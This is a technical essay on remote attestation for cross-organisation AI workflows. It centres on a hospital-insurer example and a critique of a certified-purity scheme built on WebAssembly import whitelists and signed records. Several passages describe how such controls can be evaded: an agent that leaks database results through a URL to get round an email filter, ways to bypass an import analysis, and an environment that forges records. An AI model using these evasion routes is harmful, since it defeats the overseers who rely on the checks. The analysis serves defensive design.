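# Remote attestation between organisations that run AI: what a verifier can and cannot conclude

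## What remote attestation is and what a verifier may want to establish

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a computer gives a distant party signed evidence of its state and the software it is running. Organisations use it when they depend on a machine that somebody else operates. For instance, a bank can refuse to transact with a server whose software it does not recognise, and a company that rents cloud machines can check what they have loaded before sending them private data. Organisations that run AI have the same need when one hands a step of its work to a model or agent on another's computers and cannot see how the answer was produced.

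Suppose a hospital wants to book a spinal scan that the patient's insurer must approve first. AI use in such reviews is growing, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). The hospital's AI workflow, a chain of model calls and ordinary programs, sends the patient's record to the insurer's AI workflow and receives an approval a few seconds later. The hospital must then decide whether to act on it. The insurer has promised that an audited program makes these decisions and that the program cannot copy the record anywhere else, but the hospital cannot enter the insurer's data centre to check. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) describes the general case, in which organisation A's workflow calls organisation B's, and argues that A needs cryptographic evidence about B's software because it would otherwise have only B's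 word.

### Hashes, signatures and quotes

A hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from a file. Changing a single byte of the file changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes over a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key was used to sign exactly that message. The check does not show whether the message is true, and this limitation causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

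A measurement is a hash of the code and configuration that a machine has loaded. Machines often keep measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip whose registers software can extend but cannot set to a chosen value. When the machine loads a component with hash $m$, the chip extends a register by replacing its value $r$ with $H(r \,\|\, m)$, the hash of the two joined together. The final value therefore depends on the exact sequence of components loaded (Sokolov, 2026, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*).

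A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can sign a measurement of the code loaded into it. It may hold one process, as in Intel's SGX, or a whole virtual machine, as in AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. In either case, it is meant to prevent the host's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. A quote is a measurement signed by a key rooted in the hardware. It also has a free field that the software can fill with any data. A nonce is an unpredictable number that the verifier sends and that must come back inside the signed quote, so that an old quote fails the check.

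The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, promoted the TPM in the 2000s, partly for copy protection. A record company could refuse to send a song to any PC that was not running an approved player. Critics objected that the chip secured the machine against its own owner. Sokolov traces later development through a 2004 system for measuring software on Linux, Intel's SGX, and Keylime, a 2016 system that continuously checks TPM quotes from cloud servers. TEEs from AMD and Intel that cover whole virtual machines, and then GPUs with the same facility, brought the technique into commercial clouds under the name confidential computing. Cloud customers now use attestation to check a company's machines, whereas copy protection was meant to let companies check their customers' machines.

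### Roles and one exchange

The common vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues' *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9334 in January 2023. Its status is informational and it prescribes no message format, though people often call it a standard. It defines roles by what each one produces and consumes.

The attester, here the insurer's server, is the machine under examination and produces evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence and produces an attestation result. The relying party, here the hospital, uses that result to make a decision. An endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches that the attester can measure and sign correctly. A reference-value provider supplies the measurements that the verifier should expect if the right software is running. One organisation can fill several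 roles. A hospital that appraises evidence for its own use is both verifier and relying party, and is usually called the verifier for short.

With a TEE on the insurer's side, an exchange could run like this:

1. Before any patient comes into it, the manufacturer provisions the processor with a private signing key and issues a certificate for the public half. The insurer, or an auditor, publishes the measurement of the approved software build. The hospital puts the manufacturer's public key in its trust store, the list of keys whose signatures it accepts, and writes an acceptance policy, the machine-checkable rules for which evidence it will act on.
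2. The hospital's workflow connects to the insurer's server and sends a new nonce.
3. The server's hardware signs a quote that contains the measurement of the loaded code and the nonce. The server returns the quote with the certificate.
4. The hospital appraises the quote. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, divide this job into five operations: parse the request to find which policy applies, parse the evidence, check its signature and certain fields against the manufacturer's endorsement, compare the measurements with the reference values under the policy, and sign the result. The last matters only if somebody else will use the result.
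5. The hospital applies its own rule to the result. Birkholz and colleagues have the relying party start from the assumption that the attester does not comply, and a satisfactory result lifts that assumption. The hospital sends the patient's record and receives "approved".

Some action has to depend on the result of the appraisal. As Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out, a verifier that files attestations in a log nobody reads has no effect on security. Here, the result determines whether the patient's record is released.

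However, the server signed its quote in step 3, before the insurer's program had received any information about the patient. The hospital ends up with an answer and good evidence about a machine, but nothing in the five steps shows that the answer came from that machine.

### Appraising the evidence or accepting a token

The hospital could leave step 4 to an appraisal service and accept the service's signed statement of the result, called a token. Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the messages. In the passport model, the insurer's server sends its evidence to the service, receives the token and presents it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it unread to the service and waits for the result.

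NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence Verification* describes two ways for a program to appraise evidence from an NVIDIA GPU. The program can create a local verifier, which appraises the evidence in the program's own process, or a remote verifier, which uses NVIDIA's attestation service. This service, which NVIDIA runs in the cloud, validates the evidence against reference values and issues signed tokens.

The main argument for using a service is that it reduces complexity. Every TEE platform has its own evidence format, protocols and verification libraries, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that parsing certificates from untrusted sources has historically produced many vulnerabilities. A hospital that verifies evidence itself adds all of that code to its trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, and has to update it whenever a partner changes hardware.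 If it accepts tokens from a service instead, it needs a trust relationship with only one signer. It must still be able to recognise that signer. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026) treat this as the bare minimum in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, an IETF working draft. They also want each result to include the attester's identity, some indication of how fresh the result is, and graded claims about the machine.

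The hospital gives up control of the rule for what to accept. If the service accepts a firmware version that the hospital would have refused, the hospital cannot tell from a plain yes-or-no token.

A hospital that appraises a server's evidence itself is less independent than one might expect, because it usually checks that evidence against the manufacturer's account of what to expect. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a workflow in which the comparison happens locally but the reference values and certificate status come from NVIDIA's cloud services. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the company is both endorser and reference-value provider for its networking devices. When a server has parts from two makers, the dependence is divided between them. In Intel's architecture for a TDX machine with an NVIDIA GPU, for example,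 each company runs its own independent verifier.

### Eight claims

If the appraisal succeeds, the conclusion the hospital may draw depends on which claim it wanted to establish. People who call an AI service "attested" can mean any of eight claims, and three terms help define them. An artifact is the program, model or configuration file that a statement is about, identified by its hash. The execution environment is the runtime and underlying machine that load the artifact, apply the checks and run it. A certifier is a party that signs a statement that an artifact has a given property.

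| Claim | What has to be true | The hospital's example |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact identity | The artifact that the execution environment loaded is the one with a stated hash. | The server loaded the published build of the coverage program. |
| Certified property | The artifact with that hash has the property that a certifier has stated. | The program has no means of sending the record elsewhere. |
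| Check execution | The execution environment performed a stated check, at the stated point in the process. | The runtime checked the program's certificate before loading it. |
| Run binding | One particular output came from a stated artifact working on a stated input. | "Approved" came from this program and this patient's record. |
| Freshness | The evidence describes the present state and is not an old record replayed. | The quote reflects the server as it is now, after last night's update. |
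| Endpoint binding | The machine that the evidence describes is the machine at the other end of the connection. | The server that decrypts the record is the server that signed the quote. |
| Custody | A stated party has physical control of the machine. | The server stands in the insurer's own data centre. |
| Acceptable outcome | The result was right, safe or lawful. | The patient's policy does cover the scan. |

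Any one of these can fail while the evidence for the others is in perfect order.

A measurement most directly supports claims about artifact identity, but only for the artifacts the machine measured. A quote may cover the firmware, the operating system and the serving program but omit a model file that the program loads afterwards. Sokolov observes that attesting a particular model version requires the operator to measure the model itself into the attested state, and that not all deployments do so. If an insurer's deployment does not, the insurer could swap the model without changing the quote.

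The hospital learns little from even a complete measurement if it doesn't know what the hash represents. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit, which is why the certified property matters. The group also suggests that operators publish their binaries, backed by a transparency log, which is a public, append-only list of signed statements. The log stops an operator from quietly deploying a malicious build and hiding the fact later, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software.

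An artifact keeps its certified properties wherever it runs, but each execution of a check happens on a particular machine. If the insurer's program includes a filter that screens out discriminatory reasons, the program's hash establishes that the filter is in the code but not that it ran, because a setting outside the measured configuration could have switched it off. McCann's attestation record combines a certifier's statement about the artifact with the execution environment's statement about its own checks, and each statement has its own signature.

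With only the five-step exchange, the insurer could keep the approved program idling on an attested server while a clerk in another building typed the answers. Run binding prevents this. The attester usually puts a hash of the output, together with the nonce, in the quote's free field, so that an output substituted later won't match. To meet the definition in the table, the signed data must also link the output to the artifact and the input, since a hash of the word "approved" alone could apply to any patient.

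Freshness is easy to overestimate. A returned nonce proves that the hardware signed the evidence after the verifier created the nonce, but the measured values inside may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues give a test that accounts for both delays. Let $t_{NS}$ be the time the verifier sent the nonce and $t_{RG}$ the time it produced its result, both on its own clock. Let $t_{VG}$ be the time the attester generated the value in question and $t_{EG}$ the time it generated the evidence, both on the attester's clock. The value is recent enough, for a threshold $T$ that the policy sets, if

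$$(t_{RG} - t_{NS}) + (t_{EG} - t_{VG}) < T.$$

Because each bracket uses a single clock, the two machines need not agree on the time. If the insurer's server took its measurement at boot forty days ago and the exchange lasts two seconds, the first bracket is two seconds and the second is forty days. The hospital observes only the first bracket and relies on the attester to report the second correctly, but many TEEs have no trustworthy clock. Signed timestamps or periodically broadcast markers can be used instead of nonces. With all three methods, the server's state can change immediately after it signs.

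Endpoint binding matters because the hospital sends the record over TLS, the web's ordinary encryption protocol, and that connection may end at a gateway in front of the attested server. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) require that the environment the client has checked and accepted be the same one that can read the client's data. A genuine TLS certificate and a genuine quote do not help the hospital if they belong to different machines. Some designs meant to join the two have failed. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research in which none of seven methods prevented a relay to a malicious machine.

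Custody matters because someone with physical access to a machine can attack it in ways that a remote intruder cannot. A manufacturer's endorsement covers every genuine chip of a model, including any that an attacker has bought. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that owners run their own endorser, which vouches only for the devices they own. *TEE Anchor* (2026) applies this idea to TEEs, using an organisation's endorsement to establish whose machine the attester is. The Trusted Computing Group mentions using serial numbers and checking that a device is in the expected data centre. A processor cannot measure which building it is in, so all of these methods depend on someone's inventory being correct.

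The hospital cares most about the claim that the outcome is acceptable, which attestation supports least. Sokolov writes that even a perfect appraisal of the platform does not show whether an action was authorised. It also does not show whether the action was medically or legally correct. The audited program can misread the patient's policy even when it has been freshly measured and is running on the right machine in the right building. If a certifier had tested the program on ten thousand past cases and found few errors, that would be a certified property and a good reason for some confidence. But someone would still have to check the terms of the policy and the facts in the record to determine whether this patient's scan is covered.

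## A record with two signatures for AI workflow steps

The insurer has promised that its program cannot copy the patient's record anywhere else. The program's hash does not show whether that is true, so somebody has to examine the program and vouch for the result. McCann, of the company Mashin, proposes a way to do this mechanically for steps in Mashin's AI workflow system. Each program's compiled file must contain a short list of every outside function the program can call. A certifier signs a statement about the list. The machine that runs the program signs a second statement, which covers the first and describes the software that ran the program.

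### Programs that can only make requests

A workflow step might call a language model, fetch a web page or start another workflow. Programmers call these actions effects because they reach outside the program. In LangChain and similar toolkits for building AI workflows, programs perform their own effects. McCann objects that developers must then add permission checks and logging by hand wherever a program performs one, so the safeguards depend on nobody forgetting to add them.

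*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web, with a filter that checks its outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent queries the database, encodes the result in a web address and opens that address in the browser. The data gets out because the filter covers only email. Inspecting programs beforehand is not a general remedy either, because by Rice's theorem (1953) no algorithm can decide for every program in a general-purpose language whether it will ever break a given policy.

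McCann's solution is to take effects away from the program altogether. The program for a step, which McCann calls an executor, is a function

$$\mathit{plan}: \mathit{StepConfig} \times \mathit{Context} \rightarrow (\mathit{Result} \times [\mathit{Directive}]) \cup \mathit{Error}.$$

It receives the step's settings and the data available to it, and returns either an error or a result with a list of directives. A directive is data that describes an effect, and creating one does not send anything. For example, an `HTTPRequest` directive contains a method, an address, headers and a body, while an `LLMCall` directive contains a model name and prompts.

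A separate component, the interpreter, then goes through the list. For each directive, it checks the trust level, the permissions and whether the workflow is in a phase that allows the effect, and runs any extra checks that the organisation has attached. If all of these succeed, it performs the effect, validates the result and records what happened. No other code performs effects, so all the checks can go in one place. The interpreter compares a finished request with the rules and never has to predict what a program will do, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent it from making these checks. Databases have long worked in a similar way, with a program stating a query and the database engine executing it.

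The hospital gets a narrower assurance than the insurer's promise. A certifier can vouch that the program can send the patient's record out only through a request that the insurer's interpreter checks. McCann calls a program pure if it cannot perform effects itself, so a program that puts the record in the address of an `HTTPRequest` directive is still pure. Only the interpreter's rules can stop that request, and McCann notes that a system with a bad policy will enforce it faithfully.

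### Why a list of imports is enough

The scheme fails if a program can perform effects without going through the interpreter. Mashin's system runs on BEAM, the virtual machine of the Erlang language, and it originally relied on an analysis of which modules each program imported. McCann identifies five ways around this analysis: a program could call a function whose name it assembled at runtime, evaluate text as code, load a native library, start an external process or load a new module. In McCann's example of a name assembled at runtime, a program builds the name of Erlang's web client, `httpc`, from fragments of text and then calls it, so its imports look harmless. An analyser can search for known tricks, but by Rice's theorem it cannot catch all of them without false alarms. An analyser strict enough to reject everything doubtful would also reject most ordinary programs in Elixir, the BEAM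 language that Mashin's developers use.

McCann therefore requires programs in WebAssembly, a portable bytecode that compilers can produce from languages such as Rust and C. According to the WebAssembly project's *Security* page, a module must declare at load time all the functions it can access. WASI's *Security* adds that a module starts with no access to the outside world and can do only what the host grants. A call instruction refers to its target by number, and no instruction turns text into a function to call, so the `httpc` trick has no equivalent. A module can choose a target from a table while it runs, but in McCann's design the table contains only the module's own functions and those it imports.

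The imports therefore limit what the program can do, and anyone with the compiled file can read them. McCann defines a whitelist $\mathcal{W}$ of permitted imports with two kinds of function. Data functions handle memory, text, arithmetic and JSON, and read data the host supplies. Directive constructors, such as `directive_http_request`, add a description of an effect to an output list. The whitelist leaves out WASI, WebAssembly's standard interface to files, networks and clocks, because WASI gives programs the access that McCann wants to deny them.

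The paper's main theorem states that a program whose imports all belong to $\mathcal{W}$ is pure. The program's functions can call only each other and its imports, so if all the imports are pure, nothing the program can reach performs an effect. This argument does not depend on what the code does, so it holds even if the program's author is hostile. A second theorem shows that WebAssembly has no instruction that would support any of the five ways around the old check.

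These proofs are pen-and-paper, although Mashin's *Research*, the company's list of its papers, describes all its proofs as machine-checked. McCann's companion paper *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) contains the machine-checked part, which establishes that no effect escapes the interpreter's checks, assuming the programs are pure. The purity paper supplies that assumption.

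It does so only if five components work correctly: the WebAssembly runtime, the host's implementations of the whitelisted functions, the whitelist itself, the gate that checks certificates, and the interpreter. Previously, Mashin had to trust about 37 program modules, some 17,000 lines, and every program added later. Five components that reviewers can examine are a clear improvement, but they are not small, and they change. The runtime is Wasmtime, and Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) announced fixes for 12 vulnerabilities in the same month that McCann's paper appeared. Two were critical flaws that could let a program escape its sandbox and perform effects regardless of what its import list contains. One of these was in compiler rules that researchers had formally verified, but nobody had updated the verification model after a later change to the code.

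### Proof-carrying code

The idea of sending a program together with something the recipient can check goes back to the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), an operating system kernel publishes a safety policy, an application submits machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the code. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) sets out the general method in three stages. The producer compiles the program and finds a proof, the consumer validates the proof, and the program can then run many times with no further checks. Finding a proof may be slow and need human help, but the producer does it only once. The consumer can validate the proof quickly, using an algorithm simple enough to trust.

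Necula's main example is a short, hand-optimised assembly function that sums the integers in a list. It has to respect the way a particular compiler lays out data in memory. An algorithm derives a logical formula from the instructions, and if the formula is provable, the function is safe. The producer attaches a proof to the code. The consumer recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves it. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, validation will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the code is safe.

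The consumer needs no cryptography for this. Necula considered signatures a weak basis for trusting code because they depend on personal authority, and even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously.

McCann keeps the division of labour but proves something much simpler. The "proof" is the import list with a label on each entry, and a recipient checks it by reading part of the file and comparing it with the whitelist. McCann concedes that this is closer to an attestation than to a proof in Necula's sense. McCann also brings back the signature, which Necula did without. A recipient who has the compiled file hardly needs the signature, since it can read the imports itself. The signature is more useful to a recipient who has only the file's hash, or who wants a named party to be accountable for the classification.

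### The certificate and the gate

Let $E$ be the compiled program and $H$ the hash function SHA-256. The purity proof is

$$\pi = (\mathit{imports}(E),\ \mathit{classify}(\mathit{imports}(E)),\ \mathit{conclusion}).$$

The first field is the complete list of imports in the file. The second field labels each import as a data function, a directive constructor or a disallowed import. The conclusion is "pure" if no import is disallowed, and "impure" otherwise.

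The certifier then issues the certificate

$$C = (H(E),\ H(\pi),\ \sigma,\ \mathit{metadata}), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{cert}},\ H(E) \,\|\, H(\pi)).$$

$H(E)$ identifies the program and $H(\pi)$ identifies the proof. The signature $\sigma$, made with the certifier's private key $k_{\text{cert}}$, ties the two together, so that nobody can attach the proof for a harmless program to a different one. This is McCann's third theorem, which assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find two files with the same hash. The metadata records the certifier's identity, the time, and the versions of the whitelist and certificate format. By this definition, $\sigma$ does not cover the metadata.

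Before a program runs, the runtime passes it through a gate that performs six checks and stops at the first failure:

1. The certifier's signature is valid for the hashes of this program and this proof.
2. The program's hash matches the one in the certificate.
3. The proof's hash matches the one in the certificate.
4. The imports that the gate reads from the program file match those listed in the proof.
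5. Every import is on the current whitelist.
6. The proof's conclusion is "pure".

The gate performs checks 4 and 5 on the program itself, without relying on the certifier. McCann describes check 4 as the critical second line of defence, because a forged certificate would still have to match the imports the gate finds. Check 5 uses the current whitelist, so if Mashin removes a function from the list, the gate rejects programs that import it. After accepting a program, the gate remembers its hash and skips the signature check on later runs until the whitelist version or the certifier's key changes.

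The fourth theorem is that no WebAssembly program runs in the system without passing the gate, because the code has no other way to reach the program's `plan` function. Mashin's existing Elixir programs stay under the older import analysis because no compiler from BEAM to WebAssembly exists. The system records which method it used for each run. McCann requires certification from the start for programs from third parties and partner organisations.

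### The record and its verification

The gate protects the organisation that runs it. The hospital is somewhere else and has not seen the gate do anything. For a distant verifier, McCann defines the attestation record

$$A = (C,\ \pi,\ \mathit{env},\ \sigma_A), \qquad \sigma_A = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{env}},\ H(C) \,\|\, H(\pi) \,\|\, H(\mathit{env})).$$

$C$ and $\pi$ are the certificate and proof from before. The field $\mathit{env}$ describes the execution environment: the name and version of the WebAssembly runtime, the version of the whitelist, and the public keys of the certifiers that the environment accepts. The environment signs $C$, $\pi$ and $\mathit{env}$ with its own key, $k_{\text{env}}$. Since $\sigma_A$ covers the hash of the whole certificate, it also covers the metadata that the certifier's signature leaves out.

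With the signature $\sigma$, the certifier states that the program is pure. With $\sigma_A$, according to McCann, the environment states that it verified the certificate and executed the program under the stated whitelist. In terms of the eight claims, $\sigma$ concerns a certified property and $\sigma_A$ concerns the execution of a check.

A verifier that receives $A$ proceeds in four steps:

1. It looks for the environment's public key in its trust store.
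2. It checks $\sigma_A$ against the hashes of $C$, $\pi$ and $\mathit{env}$.
3. It verifies the certificate by repeating the gate's six checks.
4. It compares $\mathit{env}$ with its own requirements, such as an approved runtime and a minimum whitelist version.

McCann also gives a formal rule for the last step, the compatibility predicate, which each organisation configures for itself.

Step 3 requires the compiled program file for checks 1, 2 and 4, although the record does not include it. As McCann emphasises, an auditor can manage without the source code, but repeating all the checks requires the compiled file. Without that file, a verifier can confirm that the certifier signed the two hashes in the certificate and that the listed imports are on the whitelist, but it must trust the certifier that the list belongs to that program.

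McCann calls this remote attestation, but unlike the hardware-based exchange between the hospital and the insurer's server, it does not require a TEE or a TPM. The key $k_{\text{env}}$ can be an ordinary key held in software, and $\mathit{env}$ contains the environment's own description of itself, not a processor's measurement. McCann regards hardware such as Intel's SGX as complementary, because SGX only protects a program from the machine's owner and certified purity only restricts what the program does. McCann suggests adding hashes of the runtime and the interpreter to the record as a possible improvement.

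The record also has no field for the patient's record or the insurer's answer. These enter through a separate chain of hashes that Mashin's system keeps for each run. For step $i$, the chain contains

$$x_i = H(\mathit{directive}_i \,\|\, \mathit{governance}_i \,\|\, \mathit{result}_i \,\|\, \mathit{cert}_i \,\|\, x_{i-1}),$$

where each named item is itself a hash: of the directive, of the checks applied to it, of the result and of the program's certificate. Including $x_{i-1}$ means that nobody can change an earlier step without changing every later value. When the run finishes, the system hashes the last link together with the workflow's version, its input and its output. If one organisation's workflow calls another's, the caller computes one more hash from its own run hash, the other side's attestation record and the other side's run hash. An auditor can later use it to check that the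 caller has kept the same documents it received.

### From compilation to acceptance

McCann follows one program, `call`, from its source code to its entry in the hash chain. The program requests that another workflow start. Suppose the insurer uses `call` in the workflow that receives requests from hospitals. The program passes the patient's record to a second workflow, which contains the coverage rules.

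A developer compiles 147 lines of Rust into a 121 KB WebAssembly file with four imports. `get_input_len` and `get_input` let the program read its input, `set_output` returns its output, and `log` writes a message to the runtime's log. In the working system, `call` writes its directive into the JSON it returns through `set_output`, so the file imports no directive constructors. This interface is simpler than the one in the formal definitions.

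The certifier, perhaps an auditing firm that the hospital also accepts, runs a tool that reads the four imports and finds them all on the whitelist. The tool labels `log` as "pure logging", which is hard to reconcile with McCann's own definition of a pure function as one with no observable side effects outside the program's memory. A program could use `log` to write the patient's details into the insurer's log files without creating a directive, so the interpreter would have nothing to check. A verifier concerned about confidentiality would want to know who can read those logs. The program still passes the whitelist check, and the certifier signs a 1,347-byte certificate.

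Some weeks later, the hospital sends its request. The insurer's runtime passes `call` through the gate, loads it and gives it the name of the coverage workflow and the patient's record. The program returns a single `call_machine` directive, but the record has not yet been sent anywhere. The interpreter checks that this step has permission to start the coverage workflow, starts it and adds the hash of the certificate to the chain. The coverage workflow returns "approved".

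McCann's worked case ends with the hash chain, but the verification protocol shows what would follow. The insurer's environment signs the attestation record and sends it with the answer. The hospital finds the environment's key in its trust store and checks the signature. It obtains the 121 KB file from the insurer or the certifier, hashes it, reads the four imports and compares them with the whitelist. Finally, it checks $\mathit{env}$. After the April advisories, a careful hospital would insist on a patched Wasmtime release, such as 43.0.1. If every step succeeds, the hospital accepts the record and stores it with the approval.

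So far, the hospital has checked a program that forwards a request. The coverage workflow has its own programs, and McCann's guarantee applies to each program separately, so the hospital would want a record for every one that handles the patient's data. If one of them consults a language model, it returns an `LLMCall` directive, and the model runs outside the certified program. The certificate describes the code that called the model, but contains no hash of the model and no statement about how well it interprets insurance policies.

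### Measurements

McCann tested four working programs, along with a minimal one for comparison, on a Mac with an Apple M-series processor. Each timing is the median of 50 runs after five warm-up runs.

| Program | What it requests | File size | Verification | One step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `call` | Start another workflow | 121 KB | 49 µs | 398 µs |
| `reason` | Call a language model | 133 KB | 53 µs | 275 µs |
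| `code` | Evaluate code | Not given | Not given | 256 µs |
| `memory` | Read or write stored data | Not given | Not given | 267 µs |
| Minimal test program | Not given | 22 KB | 11 µs | Not given |

The verification column covers reading the imports, comparing them with the whitelist, recomputing the hashes and checking the certifier's signature. The paper's abstract gives 39–42 microseconds for verification, but the table gives 49–53 for the two production programs. McCann does not explain the discrepancy, which makes no practical difference. The step column covers loading the program, passing data in and out and running it, but not the effect the interpreter performs afterwards. These times depend on keeping a precompiled copy of each program in memory. Without one, a step takes about 5.5 milliseconds.

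Even the slowest step in the table adds less than 0.4% to a 100-millisecond web request, and language model calls typically take several times longer than such a request. The added time is therefore not a good reason to reject the design.

McCann also ran two tests of correctness. In the first, each of the four programs returned the correct type of directive. In the second, 40 repeated runs with the same inputs, 20 per program, gave byte-for-byte identical output for each program. The paper's conclusion extends the second result to all four programs, but 40 runs at 20 per program cover only two.

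These tests measure speed and correct behaviour on one machine. None of them runs a hostile program against the gate, so the claim that the gate blocks the five ways around the old check rests on the proofs. The evaluation also has no figures for creating or verifying an attestation record, and McCann reports no trial in which one organisation checked another's record.

The claim about organisations is therefore an ambitious argument from the design. McCann writes that if the four verification steps succeed, the verifier has cryptographic assurance that the program was provably pure and ran in a conforming environment, without needing to trust the program's author, the certifier or the environment individually. The argument is most convincing for the author, since the import check works whoever wrote the file. For the certifier, it depends on the verifier's ability to repeat the classification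 from the compiled file. For the environment, the verifier has a signature from a key in its trust store and a description that it can compare with its policy. McCann expects this to let organisations connect their workflows without reviewing each other's source code or negotiating bilateral agreements, but leaves open whether two organisations' separate guarantees amount to a guarantee for the combined workflow.

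## What the two signatures prove when a signer is wrong or dishonest

The claim that the hospital need not trust the author, the certifier or the environment "individually" could mean that the hospital need not trust any of them at all, or that no single one of them can deceive the hospital while the others are honest. The second meaning is weaker and more plausible. We can test it by supposing that each party in turn is dishonest.

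McCann's threat model has only one adversary, an author who writes a program to get around the interpreter, and the proofs address that adversary. Readers have to work out from the definitions what follows if the certifier or the environment is dishonest.

### From "K says P" to P

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) develops a notation in which "$A$ says $s$" attributes the statement $s$ to the principal $A$. A principal is anything the theory attributes statements to, such as a person, a machine or a cryptographic key. If a signature on $s$ verifies under the public key $K$, the verifier may conclude that $K$ says $s$, but it does not yet know whose key $K$ is or whether $s$ is true.

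Two more premises are needed to get from there to $s$. One is about ownership: "$K$ speaks for $A$", written $K \Rightarrow A$, means that the verifier may treat whatever $K$ says as something $A$ says. The other is about reliability. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993), write "$A$ controls $s$" as an abbreviation for "if $A$ says $s$, then $s$". It expresses the verifier's trust in $A$ on that one statement. For the certifier's signature on a program $E$, the complete argument is

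$$
\left.
\begin{aligned}
&K_{\text{cert}} \text{ says } \mathit{pure}(E)\\
&K_{\text{cert}} \Rightarrow \text{Certifier}\\
&\text{Certifier controls } \mathit{pure}(E)
\end{aligned}
\right\}
\ \text{therefore } \mathit{pure}(E).
$$

The cryptography supplies only the first line, so the hospital has to assume the other two. It does so, perhaps without noticing, when it puts the certifier's key in its trust store. Relying on the environment's signature requires the same two premises, with "the environment ran $E$ after checking it" in place of $\mathit{pure}(E)$.

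In the theory of Lampson and colleagues, a verifier may believe one kind of statement without assuming that the signer is reliable. If $A$ says that $B$ speaks for $A$, the verifier may believe it, because $A$ could always have repeated $B$'s statements itself. The verifier can therefore accept the insurer's statement about which key speaks for the insurer, but it needs that assumption to believe the insurer's statements about what its server did.

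Abadi and colleagues also allow for joint signatures, where a policy trusts a statement only if two principals both make it. One liar could not produce such a record, so it would give "individually" an exact meaning. But joint signers must sign the same statement, and McCann's two signers make different statements, though these overlap. An environment that actually performs the gate's checks reads the program's imports itself, so it confirms what the certifier said about purity, but nobody confirms the environment's statement that it ran the program.

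### Who can deceive the hospital

The table assumes that any party not mentioned in a row is honest and competent.

| What goes wrong | If the hospital has the program file | If it has only the record |
|---|---|---|
| The author writes a hostile program | The hospital finds the disallowed import | The certifier and the gate should each have rejected the program |
| The certifier signs a false import list | The hospital reads the real imports and rejects the program | The hospital cannot tell, but the gate should have refused to load the program |
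| The certifier signs a false list and the gate fails to check it | The hospital reads the real imports and rejects the program | The lie succeeds |
| The environment skips the checks or runs something else | The lie succeeds | The lie succeeds |
| A whitelisted function has a side effect | The hospital accepts a false conclusion | The hospital accepts a false conclusion |

The certifier could certify a program that imports five functions, including one that writes files, and leave that one out of the list it signs. A hospital with the 121 KB file would parse it, find five imports where the proof has four, and reject the program. But a hospital with only the record could not detect the omission, because it would see four harmless imports and a valid signature.

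*Logical Attestation* (Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three bases for trusting a program. Trust is axiomatic when the verifier simply trusts the program or whoever vouched for it, analytic when an analysis predicts what the program can do, and synthetic when somebody has transformed or confined the program so that it can be trusted. If a hospital can repeat the import check, its trust is analytic. Without the file, it has only other people's word that they did the analysis, so its trust is axiomatic.

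McCann is inconsistent about whether the verifier must trust the certifier. The paper's list of components in the trusted computing base omits the certifier, which fits the claim that the verifier need not trust it. But the discussion of limitations describes the certifier as a trusted component under that same list, and warns that a thief with its key could circumvent the gate entirely. By the gate's definition, the thief could not do this, because the gate would still read the imports from the file. The theft would matter much more to a distant verifier without the file if the environment's gate was also faulty or its operator was colluding with the thief.

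Deception by the environment's signer is harder to guard against. To deceive the hospital, the insurer needs the certificate and proof for `call`, neither of which is secret. It writes a description that names an approved runtime and a recent whitelist. It then hashes the three documents and signs the hashes with its own key. It doesn't need to install a WebAssembly runtime. All four of the hospital's verification steps succeed, and the program file can't expose the deception because it shows only what `call` could have done if it had run.

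A signer can issue false records without acting in bad faith. For example, an engineer might have the system prepare records at startup to save time, and a later release might route requests to a different server while the system keeps sending the old records.

Lampson and colleagues considered this kind of trust unavoidable. In their system, a machine checks a program's credentials before loading it but does not have to keep them for anyone else, because anyone who trusts a machine to run a program must also trust it not to lie about which program it is running. On this point McCann's claim is wrong under both meanings, because a dishonest environment can deceive the hospital by itself, even if the author and certifier are honest.

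Nexus, an operating system that Sirer and colleagues built, has a less exposed signer. Its kernel holds a signing key that the machine's TPM ties to the measurements taken at boot, so an attacker who boots a modified kernel cannot use the key. Statements that leave the machine have the form "TPM says kernel says process says $S$". In McCann's record, the chain begins with the environment's key, which may be an ordinary file on the insurer's disk. With a hardware quote, the hospital could place part of its trust in the chip's manufacturer instead of the insurer.

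### When both signers are honest

The last row of the table is different because nobody lies. The certifier correctly reports that every import is on the whitelist, and the environment correctly reports that it ran the program. The program still performs an effect without a directive because one of the whitelisted functions isn't pure. For example, a JSON function might send its input to a crash-reporting service whenever parsing fails. The program file doesn't reveal this because it contains only the names of the whitelisted functions, while their code is part of the runtime on the insurer's machine.

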